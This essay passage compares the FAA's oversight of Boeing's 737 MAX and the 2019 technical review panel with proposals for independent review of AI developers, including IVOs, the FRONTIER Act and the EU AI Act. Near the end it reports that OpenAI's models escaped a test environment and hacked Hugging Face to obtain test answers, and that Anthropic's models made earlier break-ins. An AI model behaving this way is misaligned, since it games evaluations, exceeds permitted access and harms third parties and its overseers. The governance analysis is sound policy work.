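The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) then examined how the agency supervised Boeing's factories. It judged the FAA's processes "not effective" and made 16 recommendations. It also found that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing. Those allegations concerned production, while the 2019 panel had written about engineers who approved designs, but in both cases the FAA had trouble protecting people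 at Boeing from pressure.

Senator Tammy Duckworth, who then chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, recalled the "permissive policies that allowed Boeing to sell flawed aircraft" in her office's statement, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*.

In November 2026 the Inspector General announced another audit, which has not yet produced findings. The audit will cover the FAA's oversight of Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026), on the German aviation site airliners.de. It will also examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk when it supervises manufacturers.

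### The return of airworthiness certificates to Boeing

The FAA kept Boeing's ODA after the crashes but withdrew one of the unit's functions, issuing airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed the ODA for three years from 1 June. From 29 September, it let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025).

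On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained this power for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) explained that production quality findings had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and that its inspectors could now spend more time looking for risks earlier in production. The FAA had also raised the MAX production limit in steps to 47 a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

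The alternate weeks provided a useful comparison between Boeing's results and the FAA's on similar aircraft. But the two sets of inspectors could agree and still both miss a defect, as the FAA had missed the fault in the Alaska Airlines aircraft. There is therefore a stronger case for moving inspectors earlier in production than for trusting the final check.

The July decision concerns individual aircraft and gives Boeing no new power over designs, as the trade magazine Airways also noted. None of the panel's main recommendations was about who should sign airworthiness certificates, so the decision does not reverse any of them.

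### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

Two later design approvals better show what the FAA learned. When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. The panel had wanted this kind of involvement for MCAS. The FAA's statement doesn't specify how much of the work Boeing's ODA did.

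The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the Act's full requirements, although Congress had exempted it from the alerting deadline. The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing expects to deliver the first one in 2027, according to the Associated Press article *U.S. aviation regulator approves long-delayed 737 Max 10 for service* (2026).

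Unfinished safety assessments now appear to hold up approval. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that the system safety assessments were only 32% complete when the MAX 10 finished its last certification flight in July, and the company still had to submit its final documents to the FAA. This does not show when the agency first saw drafts. The panel had complained that the original hazard analysis came too late to influence the design, and an assessment completed after the test flights could also come too late.

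### Recommendations still unmet

Protection from undue pressure is the most clearly unfinished work. The experts still found opportunities for retaliation more than four years after the panel raised the problem. Progress on the Changed Product Rule is harder to judge. The FAA approved both the MAX 7 and the MAX 10 with amended type certificates, so Boeing is still extending a design from 1967. The panel wanted criteria for when an old design is no longer good enough, though it did not ask the FAA to end this practice. The Act ordered a rulemaking on that question, but the order alone does not supply the criteria. The Act also did not require the study of maintenance training that the panel wanted.

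Some improvements to the aircraft itself are also still to come. Ryan reports that from October 2027, new MAX aircraft must have better protection against false angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029, ten years after the panel submitted its report, to update the aircraft they already fly.

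## Can the panel serve as a model for reviewing AI developers' own safety assessments?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review offers a good method for checking a developer's safety assessment, but it had no power to make anyone act on its findings. It is also not an established template in AI governance. Three AI policy texts that cite Boeing draw on the crashes or on outside approval of aircraft, and their discussions of Boeing do not mention the panel. They go further than the panel did by calling for reviewers who are independent of the company.

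### What AI writers take from Boeing

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set safety goals for AI and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for their business. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time.

Clark and Hadfield treated the crashes as a failure of self-regulation. They noted that before the ODA, the FAA appointed engineers inside a manufacturer who reported directly to the agency, whereas under the ODA, Boeing chose and managed them. As an alternative, they imagined manufacturers spinning off a safety company that the FAA would oversee. Its goal might be to guarantee that a new aircraft is safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly it within a day. Such a company would have had reason to test MCAS with ordinary pilots, and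 its staff would not have answered to managers who wanted quick approval.

Clark and Hadfield also warned that private regulators fail without well-funded government oversight. They cited a 2015 audit of the FAA's supervision, which found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf and had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should use non-public information to verify the leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. They favour private auditors under public oversight because they think governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, while a purely private system could become a formality. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI models and could gain business from such a system.

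Their account of the 737 MAX stresses the pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. The panel reported that these employees faced undue pressure. In a Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced it, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The House Transportation Committee dates the survey to November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

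In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make a simpler comparison. They write that if Boeing found a structural problem during testing, it would not be the only body deciding whether the aircraft was ready to fly. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI. The comparison is right about the law, since the FAA issues the type certificate. But the FAA approved the MAX without understanding MCAS, so outside approval adds little safety if the approver relies on the company's analysis.

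### How much of the aircraft did Boeing certify?

Brundage and colleagues also write that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. They cite the House report, but its chapter on delegation gives different figures. The 96% appeared earlier in a New York Times investigation. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019) reported, citing an unnamed FAA official, that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96% of "its own work". That figure refers to Boeing's work in general, not to parts of the 737 MAX, and describes the situation a year after the first MAX model received its certificate.

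According to the House Transportation Committee, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* also gives 87%, from the Inspector General's audit. The panel put the initial share at about 40% of certification plans, so the starting figure depends on what one counts. The higher figure of 94% in the House report is an average for four US manufacturers in 2018.

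The best-supported figure for the MAX is therefore 87% of certification tasks delegated to Boeing by late 2016. This is a poor measure of risk, because a task count gives a trivial item the same weight as MCAS. It matters more that the FAA had delegated the MCAS safety documents.

### Does the reviewer have to be independent?

Brundage and colleagues conclude from the case that auditors must be "genuinely independent third parties". The Boeing survey supports this conclusion, as does the Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 finding that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure enough independence.

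The panel was more tolerant of delegation, provided the FAA supervised it properly. Hart told the Senate that the panel took no position in its recommendations on whether delegation was desirable. It asked the FAA to make the ODA less bureaucratic so that important information about a design would reach the agency. The Secretary of Transportation's Special Committee also opposed any move to "systematically dismantle" the existing system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

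Hart expected more delegation because specialists are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues give the same shortage as one reason for using private auditors. Under either approach, public officials still need enough expertise to judge the work of whoever does the checking. The FAA's Boeing office shows how easily that expertise can disappear. Kitroeff and colleagues reported that two engineers with 50 years of combined experience left the office midway through the MAX's development. Their replacements on the flight controls, including MCAS, were an engineer with little experience in the field and a new hire three years out of a master's degree.

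Reviewers also need authority, as well as independence from the company. FAA engineers worried that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cables controlling the MAX's rudder, and most of those working on the issue wanted Boeing to change the design. Boeing objected, and in 2015 FAA managers overruled the engineers, partly because the programme was so far along. An outside AI reviewer could also be overruled if its findings went only to officials reluctant to delay a release.

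The argument for independence implies that someone outside the developer should judge whether an AI model is safe enough. The panel's position implies that developers could keep doing much of the testing, provided a public authority understood the models, kept the most important judgements for itself and learned of changes. That condition is not met in the United States, where no federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The FAA delegated a power that it held by law and could take back, as it did with the issuing of airworthiness certificates, which it returned to Boeing in July 2026. AI developers are not using a delegated power when they assess their own models, so the panel's acceptance of delegation does not support leaving them to assess themselves.

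### Who would review AI developers?

Several governments have created or proposed outside review of AI. The arrangements differ most in who chooses the reviewers and what happens after a bad result.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 panel | The FAA and the authorities it invited | The FAA considers the recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | The developer, from licensed organisations | Federal overseers receive the report; under the revised bill, the government could block a dangerous model |
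| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, from up to five approved organisations | The developer goes without certification that would help it in court |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |
| Testing by national AI institutes | The governments, if the developer agrees to testing | The developer decides |

As introduced in the House in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Supporters disagree about what an IVO should examine. Freedman and Hadfield want it to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A Fathom op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind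 AI debate*, describes a "crash test of the products themselves". That is closer to flight testing than to the work of the panel, which mostly compared documents and questioned the people who had written them.

The bill has since changed. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The 2019 panel had no comparable authority behind it.

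Connecticut has gone furthest among the states. Its 2026 AI law creates a multiyear pilot that lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it entirely from liability. California's SB 813, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits, failed in 2026, and Virginia is studying the idea. Fathom, the best-known supporter of the FRONTIER Act, proposes voluntary certification, which is less strict than the act as introduced.

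The main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their own reviewers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives an IVO a financial reason to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield's own account of credit rating agencies supports the objection. The agencies, which are paid by the issuers of securities, gave top ratings to investments that collapsed in 2008. Brundage and colleagues also cite Enron, which paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron failed.

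An IVO would still be more independent of the developer than Boeing's ODA was of Boeing, because its staff would work for a separate company with other clients. Clark and Hadfield propose that governments license private regulators, protect competition among them and penalise those that fail to deliver the required results. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public body to inspect the auditors. These measures would help, but the developer would still choose whom it pays. The regulator would address this problem more directly by assigning the IVO and setting its fee.

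AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. Freedman and Hadfield also want insurers involved, but they expect an insurance market to emerge only after independent verification gives insurers something to rely on. If they are right, an insurance mandate would first need reviewers much like IVOs.

The European Union's arrangement avoids this conflict of interest. Under its AI Act, the Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert it to a general-purpose model that appears to pose a serious risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever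 is higher. The 2019 panel had far less power, but its findings were public, while the Act's article on evaluations does not require the Commission to publish what it finds.

Joint testing by national AI institutes is the closest parallel to the panel's international membership. In 2024 the British and American institutes together tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their results. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the two institutes has found safety problems that developers then fixed. But participation is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the process can decline to submit its next model.

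Most AI reviews fall furthest short of the panel in their level of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in January 2026 had only the access of an ordinary user. A few government tests examined a model's written reasoning or a company's internal documents. The panel worked from Boeing's own compliance documents, despite the restrictions on it.

### Where the comparison with aviation weakens

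Aviation had detailed rules to check a design against, but AI has few. Brundage and colleagues call AI evaluation standards "nascent" and warn that verifying a company's claims achieves little if the claims are trivial. An IVO without binding standards might only confirm that a developer had followed its own weak policy. However, detailed rules did not make the MAX safe. Some of the panel's most useful work was on the rules themselves and on assumptions that nobody had tested, such as the assumed four-second pilot response. Reviewers can look for untested assumptions in an AI safety assessment before any agreed standard exists.

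Speed is a harder problem. The MAX's certification took five years and the panel's review more than five months, whereas Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions about an AI system to become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest periodic deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring plus reviews after major changes for the rest. A panel like the 2019 one would suit the periodic reviews but would be too slow to approve each new model.

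The foreign authorities on the panel could also decide whether the MAX flew in their own jurisdictions. Because EASA could bar it from European service, Boeing had to answer EASA's questions whatever the FAA thought. Few governments have similar power over AI models, although the EU now does. Clark and Hadfield describe a possible substitute in medical devices, where regulators in five countries accept a single audit by an approved private organisation and jointly oversee the auditors. They argue that a company is unlikely to capture five or six governments at once. By August 2018 the scheme covered 2,711 manufacturers, but it works because each country already controls its own market.

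Finally, the panel met after 346 people had died. Brundage and colleagues hope to build AI auditing without waiting for a catastrophe, and near-misses could prompt reviews earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its records and found three earlier break-ins at other companies, which its models had carried out after a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

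The public learns of an airliner crash immediately, and independent investigators examine the wreckage. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of the AI incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face noticed the suspicious activity itself, so OpenAI's incident might have become public anyway, but nobody detected Anthropic's incidents when they happened. An AI panel that met only after incidents became known would therefore depend on developers to disclose them, so mandatory incident reporting would have to come first.

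### A model that changes after its assessment

The MCAS case suggests a test for any AI review: whether the reviewers would notice that a product had changed beyond what its safety assessment covered. The example below is an inference from that case, with invented numbers, and comes from neither the panel nor the AI writers.

Suppose a developer assesses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, on tasks of up to 10 steps. It estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step. The chance of at least one harmful action in a task is then:

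1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10 ≈ 0.1%

Before release, the developer lets the agent work for up to 1,000 steps. The model is the same and so is the risk at each step, but the chance for the longest tasks becomes:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent is no more error-prone on long tasks. If it is more error-prone, the risk is higher still.

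The developer might not update its assessment if the model has not changed, even when the system that relies on the model has. Boeing kept the same angle-of-attack sensor but changed MCAS, which relied on it. Kitroeff and colleagues report that the early version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees and the later one by up to 2.5 degrees each time it triggered. The documented analysis that the panel saw stopped at Revision C, before Boeing extended the software to low speed.

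Two existing proposals would help catch the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed reviewing "areas affecting a change", which here would mean reassessing the unchanged model in its new role. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they are no longer met. A finding that was valid for 10 steps would lapse once the developer allowed more.

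Reviewers would also need the histories of the product and its assessment, so that they could compare the two as the panel did. Someone testing the released agent from outside might see it do harm, but could not tell that the developer's assessment had stopped at 10 steps.

No reviewer can examine every update, so someone must decide which changes are significant enough to review. Boeing decided this for MCAS, and concluded that extending the system to low speeds required no new assessment. An AI developer that alone decides which changes to report could make the same mistake, and its reviewers would not know there was anything to check.
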